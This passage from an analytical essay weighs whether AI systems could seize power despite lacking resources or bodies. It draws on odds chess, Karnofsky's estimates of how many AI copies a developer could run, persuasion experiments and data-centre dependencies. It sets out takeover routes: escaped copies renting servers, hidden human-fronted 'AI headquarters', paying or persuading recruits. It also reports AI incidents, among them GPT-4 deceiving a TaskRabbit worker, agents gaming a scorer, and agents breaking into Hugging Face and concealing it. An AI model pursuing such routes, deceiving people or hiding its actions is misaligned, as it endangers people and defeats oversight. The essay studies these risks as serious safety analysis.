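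Chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.76. A performance rating reverses this calculation, estimating a player's rating from their actual score. The performance rating of an engine that starts without a piece is roughly the rating a human would need to break even against it. An international master is usually rated around 2400 and a grandmaster above 2500.

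Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports results from blitz games that Leela started without one of its rooks. Its opponents were grandmasters from the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2714. Most games gave each player three minutes plus two seconds per move. Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, for a score of 75 per cent and a performance rating of 2909.

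The Jerusalem event gave people much more time, 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, and offered prize money. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, Leela won 18 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5, a performance rating of 2321. It played at blitz speed and handled up to 12 games at once on a single graphics chip. With the same handicap, Leela performed almost 600 points worse when people had time to think.

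| What Leela gives up | Time for the human | Rating at which a human breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | about 2850 |
| Queen | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | about 2350 |
| Queen | 10 minutes + 5 seconds per move | about 2150 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | about 2600 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | about 2900 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 2321 measured, about 2400 estimated |
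| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | about 2600 estimated |

These ratings are on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. The figures for full queen odds are April 2025 estimates by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, and Leela has improved since then. The estimate for slow games at knight odds rests on very few games. Leela also does better with White. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), an online discussion, cites a survey of queen-odds games at three minutes plus two seconds a move, with a break-even rating of 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black. Those two ratings are on the scale of the website Lichess, which runs higher than FIDE's.

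In the latest test, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela played without its queen against opponents who played without one knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a match of 30 games. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games with three minutes plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best player lost by 32 to 25. According to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Hikaru Nakamura, another of the strongest, drew a very fast match in which Leela had no queen and he had all his pieces. Nakamura lost blitz matches by 14 to 2 when Leela played without a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without a rook.

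In the nineteenth century, strong players thought a rook was the largest handicap anyone could give an experienced club player. Engines have passed that limit partly by learning what mistakes people make. An ordinary engine assumes its opponent will find the best reply, which is a poor assumption for a side that would lose against best play. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match in which a version of Leela trained for odds games started each game without one of its knights and beat a grandmaster with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. With the same handicap, the earlier engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters.

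Leela trains by playing games in which it starts without a piece against networks that imitate human players. Each Leela network trains on between 100,000 and about 500,000 of these games, according to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Another developer says in the same discussion that the search treats the human as a weak player throughout, so it looks for moves that people are likely to answer badly. Leela keeps the position complicated and avoids exchanging pieces. In Jerusalem, nobody who played with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another engine, beat Leela at rook odds, and some people lost with 92 per cent.

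In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur rated about 1100 describes his games against Stockfish, an engine without this special training. He needed about 20 games to get a draw and 30 more to get a win. He suggested that a grandmaster with missing pieces might do better against him than Stockfish did, because a grandmaster could choose traps that he in particular would miss. Leela has since learned to set traps for people in general.

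Online results probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who keep winning get bored and stop, while people who keep losing play on. People may also copy Leela's fast play and resign too early. In a dispute over the 2026 challenge, a chess programmer objected that blitz results prove nothing because people make silly errors at that speed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, accepted that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. The Jerusalem games, which were slow and offered prizes, are therefore the better test, and they still show that an extra rook is not enough for most good players.

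Another participant in that dispute pointed out that a human who played well would always win at these odds, so Leela can't even draw unless the human blunders. Leela's skill made up for its missing pieces to the extent that people made mistakes, and they made fewer when they had more time and there were fewer pieces on the board.

### What a chessboard leaves out

Leela has the full rules of chess and the position of every piece. Its developers can have it play hundreds of thousands of practice games against programs that imitate humans, and by December 2025 its odds versions had played more than a million real games against people. An AI could not fight a million practice wars against humanity, and simulated wars would be only as good as its knowledge of the world. Kaufman has said that data on which swindles work is harder to get in ordinary life than in chess, though he expects such swindles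 to become a problem eventually.

A human chess player also can't ask a friend for help, bring more pieces or switch the computer off. Leela can lose a game and play again, so breaking even over many games counts as a success, but an AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get another chance. So odds chess probably overstates what the same advantage in skill could achieve elsewhere.

Other features of chess limit the advantage of skill. Pieces can't change sides the way the Aztecs' subjects did. A player can't invent a weapon or hide that a game is in progress, and each side gets one move at a time. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* argues that superhuman search is worth more when there are more possibilities to search. Once Leela has only a few pieces left, a human can check each of its possible moves. The world has vastly more possibilities than a chessboard, but an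 AI would also know much less about where each one leads.

### Can enough intelligence overcome any shortage?

Bostrom argues that an AI with cognitive superpowers could overcome an initial shortage of resources by using those powers to get money, computers and human helpers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that we can predict who would win a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence without predicting how. Someone playing chess against Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. They expect a superintelligence to exploit facts about the world that people have not discovered.

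The chess comparison is persuasive for a game that starts with equal pieces. If the AI starts without its queen and the human has plenty of time, it's no longer obvious who will win. The appeal to undiscovered facts is stronger, because an AI that found them could act in ways nobody had thought to guard against. Gunpowder was a little like this for the Aztecs. How much this would help an AI depends on how many such discoveries remain and how quickly it could make them.

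Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks a superintelligent AI's advances would come slowly. He calls the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues that nobody can work out how to stop ageing just by thinking about existing research, because somebody has to run experiments, and living cells take time to grow. A defender of superintelligence can reply that a better thinker would need fewer experiments. AlphaFold supports both views. It predicts in minutes protein structures that might have taken a laboratory months to determine, but it was trained on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out.

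Prediction has limits too. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has studied chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and grows at a rate λ, a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, after a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

If forecast errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten days of useful forecast, since 2^10 is roughly a thousand. Grace therefore doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can, and thinks people may already be close to the best possible performance in some other tasks. This is a serious objection to any plan that depends on a long chain of exact predictions, but it matters less for an agent that can watch what happens and adjust. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, and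 Leela doesn't need to predict which mistake its opponent will make.

Grace also doubts that individual intelligence made humans powerful. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation among huge numbers of people. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace infers that we should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society's weapons research.

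In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better technology. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society can limit the power it gives AI systems even as those systems become more capable.

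But unlike the Stone Age genius, an AI could start by reading much of what humanity has written. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating. They would still lack money, legal rights and people's trust unless somebody granted them. The Hugging Face attack shows that an AI can sometimes gain access that nobody granted. Stealing a reputation or a seat in government is much harder, and keeping either after the theft is discovered is harder still.

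Grace finds little evidence that the more intelligent side usually wins. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a modest reward. Grace rejects the objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to mean much, because they differ a great deal at particular tasks. In chess, for example, computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. Still, none of the people in the income comparison was trying to defeat the others, and an IQ of 130 is a far smaller advantage than the one Bostrom has in mind. The evidence counts against a slight advantage in intelligence being decisive, but has little bearing on a vast one.

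Grace leaves open whether the more intelligent side would catch up with a side that started with more of everything else. That depends on how quickly intelligence produces new resources. Suppose humanity starts with a million times more resources than an AI, and humanity's resources stay constant. The AI needs about 20 doublings to catch up, since 2^20 is roughly a million. This takes about 20 months if its resources double every month, but a century if they double every five years. A century would give people a long time to notice and intervene.

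*How dangerous is human-level AI?*, an online essay, gives several reasons why no human has taken over the world, including that ambitious people have to share their gains with those who help them and that others act together against anyone who becomes too powerful. According to the essay, a human-level AI would face much the same difficulties. It could start an online business, for instance, but there is no obvious reason it would do better than everyone else with the same idea.

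A reader of that essay suggests that would-be rulers fail because so many things can go wrong. A plan that faces a thousand obstacles, each with a 1 per cent chance of ending it, succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000). An agent skilful enough to reduce each risk to 0.1 per cent would succeed more than a third of the time. This is a good reason to think intelligence could matter far more in a long campaign than in a single contest. But some risks are bad luck that no skill can remove. If 100 of the obstacles kept their 1 per cent risk however clever the agent was, its chance of success could not exceed about 37 per cent.

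## Could many AIs of human ability do what one superintelligence could?

Cortés and Leela were both outnumbered, but their skill partly made up for it. Karnofsky's AIs have no such advantage in skill, so if they win, it will be because there are so many of them.

### Karnofsky's argument

In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet. These humans are about as numerous as the people on Earth, their numbers are growing fast, and they are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a similar population of AIs for the same reason. Each AI might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader.

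The AIs could also multiply much faster than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that had just trained the first human-level AI would have enough to run a great many copies. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. In a later interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris 2023), Karnofsky notes that people stopped turning extra wealth into extra children a couple of hundred years ago. AIs could turn extra wealth directly into more AIs. If they doubled their own efficiency, twice as many of them could work on doubling it again.

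In the interview, he assumes that no AI is ever smarter than a human. But he also says that each AI would be as capable as the most capable humans, and so more capable than the ordinary skilled worker in the usual definition.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity, and he doesn't defend this assumption in the essay. His only suggestion for how they would do it is that they could open email accounts and write to each other. When a reader asked why we should expect AIs to cooperate, he said there was no clear answer, though he thought it reasonably likely that they would share many goals if developers built them all in very similar ways. He is therefore arguing about what AIs could do if they were united, and much of the disagreement is about whether they would be.

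### Counting the copies

Karnofsky estimates that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He adapts the numbers behind this from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses the human brain as a guide to how much computing AI will need. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so

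copies running for a year = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × 3.15 × 10^7)

This gives 10^30 ÷ (3.15 × 10^21), or about 300 million copies. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Copies don't sleep, so each one works about four times the hours of a person with a 40-hour week.

Both inputs are very uncertain, because nobody knows how much computing a machine needs to match a person's thinking, or how much it would take to train such a machine. Karnofsky chose his figures to fit a world in which human-level AI arrives around 2036, and his figure for the computing needed to run the AI is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

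| Operations to train the AI | Operations per second to run a copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | about 300 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | about 30 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^14 | about 160,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^15 | about 16,000 |

The formula implies that the more computing it takes to train a human-level AI, the more copies its developer can run on the first day. If a training run the size of Grok 4's had been enough, the developer could have started with about 160,000 copies, roughly the staff of a very large company. So people who expect human-level AI soon have less reason to expect an overwhelming population from the start. But the population might not stay small for long. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 10^30 operations around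 2030.

One can also count copies without estimating the brain's computing power. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compared people and models by the number of tokens, or fragments of words, they process. It estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours processes about 240,000, so GPT-5 would equal about 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, and by that measure it equals only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the computing power used to run GPT-5 by 10^15 operations per second, a common figure for the brain, gave about 100,000.

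These figures apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could do, so they don't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. They also depend heavily on the method used to estimate them.

A company also owns more computing power than a single training run uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in 2025. If each chip did as much useful work as Epoch AI assumed in its count of digital workers, OpenAI could run about 4 million copies of an AI, each using 10^14 operations per second.

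More recent estimates for the whole world are much higher. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, base theirs on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits the production of AI chips. They estimate, as reported in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models, or billions using efficient open ones. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

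These are estimates of what the hardware could support, and delays in building data centres could slow its growth. No single company would have all the hardware, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. For comparison, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the hacking evaluation of July 2026. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions no longer seems far-fetched as a number of agents, but today's agents still can't do everything a skilled remote worker can.

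### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps by as much as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

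Karnofsky's population might already count as a collective superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, but that depends on what the group achieves, not just on its size. Humanity already has billions of minds at work in companies, universities and governments, so 300 million AIs in ordinary jobs would make the world richer without creating anything that far outperforms what exists now. If they all worked on one project and shared what they learned without loss, they would probably outperform any company or research field in history. A group of 160,000 would have a much weaker claim to being a collective superintelligence.

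A developer could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Running a copy ten times faster takes roughly ten times the computing power, so hardware that supports 300 million copies at human speed might support 3 million at a hundred times human speed, if the chips allowed it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. That is as much thinking time as 50 million people have, though the forecast assumes that these AIs are already superintelligent. A large enough population of human-level AIs could therefore become a smaller population of speed superintelligences without any of them learning anything new, which makes it hard to separate Karnofsky's scenario entirely from superintelligence.

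In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combines all three forms. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as people. He thinks this country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. His essay is often close to Karnofsky's, but it gives little direct support to the claim that numbers are enough, because it doesn't consider how dangerous the country would be if its inhabitants were merely competent and worked at an ordinary pace.

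### Work that more copies cannot speed up

A large population is useful only if it can divide up its work. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many engineers there are, they can't double the factory's output in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. If a tenth of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, adding workers can't make the job more than ten times faster. Faster workers can shorten any steps that consist of thinking, which gives a speed superintelligence an advantage over a collective one.

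Trammell argues that research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining their work. If those means improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, AI research could accelerate explosively, as the usual models predict. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve more slowly still, research may settle at a higher but steady rate of growth. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which outcome to expect.

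Computing power may be another bottleneck, because researchers need it for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out an economists' argument to this effect. Let K be the computing power available for research and L the amount of thinking that goes into it, both set at 1 today. If the two have equal weight,

pace of research = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

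When ρ is negative, plenty of thinking can't fully make up for a shortage of K, or vice versa. With ρ at −0.2 and K fixed, a thousand times as much thinking makes research only about 10 times faster, and even an unlimited amount makes it only about 30 times faster. This severely limits how much adding more AIs can speed up research, but it isn't very reassuring, because at 30 times today's pace a year's progress would take 12 days.

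Some things a hostile population of AIs might do avoid these bottlenecks. For example, ten thousand copies could try to break into ten thousand networks with almost no coordination. Inventing a new weapon is more like improving the robot factory, where the bottlenecks apply. So large numbers would probably help AIs more with fraud and hacking than with the technological surprises people fear from a superintelligence.

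AIs may also be easier to organise than people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with everything existing copies know, can read each other's code and experiment logs, and presumably won't leave to found a rival company. In a demonstration reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked on a safety research problem and shared their findings on a forum. They closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, probably several times as long as the people did, and the comparison doesn't show how much one agent could have done alone.

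### Shared mistakes and separate interests

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n copies estimate some quantity and average their answers, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r. Their average is only as accurate as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. If r is 0.5, a million copies are worth about two independent minds. Trammell makes the point with physicists. Even if every copy were as clever as Einstein, he writes, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to become able to make teams of AIs more varied than human teams, but says that today they are much less varied.

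OpenAI's agents had this weakness in July 2026, when they exchanged messages but never corrected their mistaken belief about the scorer. Shared mistakes would be particularly damaging in a conflict, because an opponent who found a trick that worked on one copy could use it on all of them.

Copies of an AI won't necessarily want the same thing, either. If each copy's goal is to finish its own task, the copies care about different tasks and become rivals when those tasks need the same chips. This wouldn't happen if their goal were for the world to contain more paperclips, since no copy would mind which of them made the paperclips. Agents that companies build to do jobs seem more likely to have the first sort of goal, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face also gave weight to each other's success.

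A conspiracy of 300 million AIs would also have many potential informers. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of telling people about the plan, about 300 would do so. The plan could stay secret only if the copies were so alike that their decisions to keep quiet weren't independent. The Hugging Face case is discouraging, since the few agents known to have considered telling a human all decided against it. But they were hiding a break-in, and an AI with fairly decent values might be much more willing to report a plan to overthrow humanity.

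### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

One objection to Karnofsky is that many companies and governments will have their own AIs, creating a balance of power in which no AI could bring down civilisation. Karnofsky replies that if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. This is true, but it assumes that AIs would coordinate, and someone who expects them to check one another doesn't expect that.

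Amodei argues that AIs may vary much less than people do. AI companies share many of their training methods, and those methods may fail in the same way everywhere. Because training is so expensive, nearly all AIs might also derive from a handful of base models. He adds that a small number of misaligned AIs could do great harm with technologies that favour the attacker, no matter how many well-behaved AIs opposed them.

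This makes it more likely that many AIs would go wrong at the same time, but not that they would cooperate. Two AIs that had both learned to grab resources, for example, would compete for them. Amodei's argument is therefore stronger for copies of a single model that share a goal than for models from different companies.

A large AI population can also help people. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky describes a hopeful outcome in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and help find and stop them, much as law-abiding people keep criminals in check today. We can therefore infer little about who would win from the number of AIs unless we also know how many would be on each side.

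Even a stable balance among AIs might not protect people, because a balance of power mainly protects those who have power of their own. In the late nineteenth century, the European powers kept each other in check while they divided up most of Africa.

### Would people act on warning signs?

Karnofsky expects warning signs before an attempted takeover but doubts that people could stop it in time. He compares the AIs to a population on the verge of revolution, which avoids isolated, hopeless attacks but moves quickly once it sees a chance to win. Until then, most of the AIs would behave well, and people would keep making more of them. Scattered incidents would occur but wouldn't persuade the whole world to stop using AI.

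OpenAI's failure to act on the early signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face fits this description fairly well. But its staff thought the signs were local problems in a test, and people might respond very differently to evidence of a plan against everyone. A revolution usually divides a society, whereas almost nobody would gain from this one. Still, many people would be making money from the AIs and would want very good evidence before switching them off.

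Karnofsky says in the interview that he wouldn't be very worried if AIs spent a decade slightly below human ability, another at about human level and another slightly above it, because people could adapt along the way. But he fears that the whole transition will take months or a few years. His answer to the objection about warning signs therefore depends partly on progress being fast, and it is much less convincing to someone who expects slow progress.

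People might react to a warning by allowing only a few human-level AIs to run. Karnofsky thinks this could be even more dangerous, because it would leave a lot of computing power free for an escaped AI to run copies of itself. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

An escaped AI would still need an enormous amount of hardware to build a large population. A million copies, each running at 10^14 operations per second, would need about 400,000 H100 chips, based on Epoch AI's assumptions about how much useful work each chip does. That is more than half the capacity of the roughly 1.1-gigawatt data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Copies scattered across thousands of rented servers would be harder to notice, but the servers' owners would expect payment.

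## Can an AI without a body overcome physical obstacles?

An escaped AI without a body needs a way to act in the physical world. It also has to pay for its servers and rely on people to keep them running. People can carry out a physical task for it in an afternoon, but its servers need upkeep for as long as it operates. If the AI disabled human society, it would have to keep them running without human help.

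### Getting people to act

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in his 2015 essay *No Physical Substrate, No Problem* that lacking a body would not stop an AI from gaining power. Powerful people rarely rely on their own bodies. Stalin, for example, did not guard his own prison camps. People obey a dictator partly because each expects the others to obey, and an AI that somehow became a dictator might stay in power the same way. But this doesn't explain how the AI would gain that position, and officials who found out that their leader was a program might doubt that others would keep obeying it.

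Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, is a closer parallel. Nakamoto published the design in 2008, dealt with collaborators only by email and on online forums, and stopped communicating in 2011. Strangers bought computers and electricity to run the network, and Nakamoto probably holds about a million bitcoins. So it is possible to become very rich or start a large project without appearing in person. But the volunteers could read the code themselves and expected to benefit, so Nakamoto never had to talk them into anything they would regret.

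Ayatollah Khomeini had to persuade Iranians to take much greater risks. From exile he sent recorded sermons into Iran on cassette tapes, and protests drove the Shah out in January 1979 while Khomeini was still in France. But Khomeini had been a prominent cleric in Iran before his exile, and his supporters already had mosques to meet in. An AI would have to build that kind of trust from nothing or work through someone who already had it.

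Paying people for help requires much less trust. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. Their organiser, Dylan Earl, had taken the job from Russia's Wagner Group over the messaging app Telegram. The case is fairly direct evidence that an employer with no physical presence can pay people to commit a serious crime. But police soon caught the men, and a court sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison, which suggests that the people such an employer hires may be easy to catch.

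Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay suggests that AIs could use money quietly, by giving human allies valuable inventions or trading strategies and asking them to rent servers and buy property. The authorities might not notice this "AI headquarters" because it would officially belong to people. Most of the work would be legal and routine, and the people doing it would not need to know they were working for an AI. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved a puzzle meant to keep out machines. The worker needed very little persuading, although researchers had given the model a good deal of help.

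Splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking jobs reduces the need for loyal helpers. It also increases the number of people who might notice something odd, and some jobs are hard to disguise.

### How persuasive are current models?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI can persuade people. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

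In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed ratings compared with this control group, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

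| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second round after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their deficit relative to the AI in the same round shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

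The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false. So the AI won by doing roughly what a good human persuader does, only much faster, rather than by understanding its listeners more deeply. In this respect it resembled Bostrom's speed superintelligence on a small scale.

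In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

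Recruiting someone for harm is a very different task. The donors gave up at most £1, which they had only just received, to help children, and they risked nothing. Someone who joined a violent plot would risk prison, have to act against their conscience, and have to keep the secret for weeks while an effect like the one in the experiment wore off. An AI could easily keep talking to a recruit for months, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the stakes were low and that people who wouldn't volunteer for such conversations may respond differently.

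On the other hand, a plotter doesn't need to persuade the average person. Suppose an AI approaches a million people, one in 100,000 agrees to help, and one in 1,000 reports the approach to the police. The AI gains ten recruits and the police receive 1,000 reports. It could do better by targeting likely recruits, but its success would still depend on the ratio of recruits to informers, which the experiments did not measure. The AISI agent's failure to win over a software maintainer is only one case, but it resembles recruitment for harm much more than a charity appeal does.

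The study is better evidence about a peaceful route to disempowerment. An AI that wanted people to hand over more authority could openly argue for that policy, and the first three experiments tested arguments about policy. A 5-point lead could decide a close vote if the AI could get enough voters to talk to it for 15 minutes shortly before polling day.

### Machines that computers already control

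Software can also do physical damage directly. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made uranium centrifuges in Iran spin until they broke, while operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about a thousand of them. But its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, needed years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the equipment, and Iran replaced the centrifuges.

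Karnofsky expects AIs to have a much easier way to control machines than breaking into them, because people will put AIs in charge of cars, robots and perhaps military drones.

Controlling existing machines is much more useful for breaking things than for making them. A program can damage a pump by running it too fast, but replacing the pump takes hands. In an interview by Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggests that superintelligences might at first coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. A human-level AI could presumably do some of this too, since a skilled person can already talk a novice through a repair. In either case, the AI would still need workers who are willing to help.

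An AI of roughly human ability could therefore do a lot in the physical world while society was working normally and few people suspected it. All of these methods rely on people or on machines that people maintain.

### What a data centre needs

A data centre's batteries can usually keep it running for a few minutes after a power cut, and its diesel generators for a day or two on stored fuel. After that it needs the electricity grid, whose operators must balance supply and demand second by second. Gas-fired power stations need a constant flow of gas. Coal-fired ones may have fuel for weeks or months, but they need staff. Solar panels and dams could run longest unattended. Cooling is even more urgent than power, because tightly packed AI chips overheat and shut down within minutes if the pumps stop.

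Some of an AI's hardware would break within months. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that one training run on 16,384 H100 chips suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Training is unusually fragile because one fault can halt the whole job, whereas a population of separate AIs would lose only the copies on the broken machine. If 10 per cent of the remaining chips failed for good each year, 59 per cent would still work after five years (0.9^5) and 35 per cent after ten. An isolated AI would probably run out of pumps, batteries and transformers before it ran out of chips.

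It could last longer by running only a small part of itself. On the assumptions behind Karnofsky's count, 10,000 copies would need about 4,000 H100s, which would use roughly 6 megawatts, including cooling. Solar panels at a sunny site produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so 24 megawatts of panels would be enough, with batteries for the night. Many existing solar farms are larger than that. With spare parts and a few robots to install them, the site might keep running for years, though the number of copies would keep shrinking.

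The AI would need new chips to stop shrinking. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced AI chips. It uses lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build, and each machine has about 100,000 parts from many suppliers. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Chipmakers also need silicon crystals, which grow in crucibles of very pure quartz, and much of that quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Each of these businesses has its own suppliers, in chains that go back to mines.

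Experienced technicians have never written down some of what an AI would need to know about their machines, so an AI that had learned mainly from text would have to rediscover it by trial and error.

### When would an AI disable itself?

Let R be how long an AI could keep enough of itself running without people. Let B be how long it would take, starting with whatever robots and supplies it had, to replace everything that people had been doing for it. An AI that disabled human society would survive only if

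R > B

For an ordinary data centre today, R is a matter of days. A solar-powered refuge might raise it to several years. B is many years at best, and with current robots the AI might never manage it. An AI that brought down human society in 2026 would therefore destroy itself too.

This gives an AI a reason not to attack only if its goals depend on what happens later and it gets the calculation right. An AI whose only goal was to put milk in the fridge by noon would have no reason to keep the power on after that. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that didn't work as they thought, and a more dangerous system could be just as wrong about how long its generators would last.

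An AI's dependence on people also protects their lives better than their freedom. The AI would have a good reason to keep the people it needs alive, but it could still take over governments while leaving miners, engineers and chipmakers at work. R would hardly matter in that case, because people would still be keeping the AI running.

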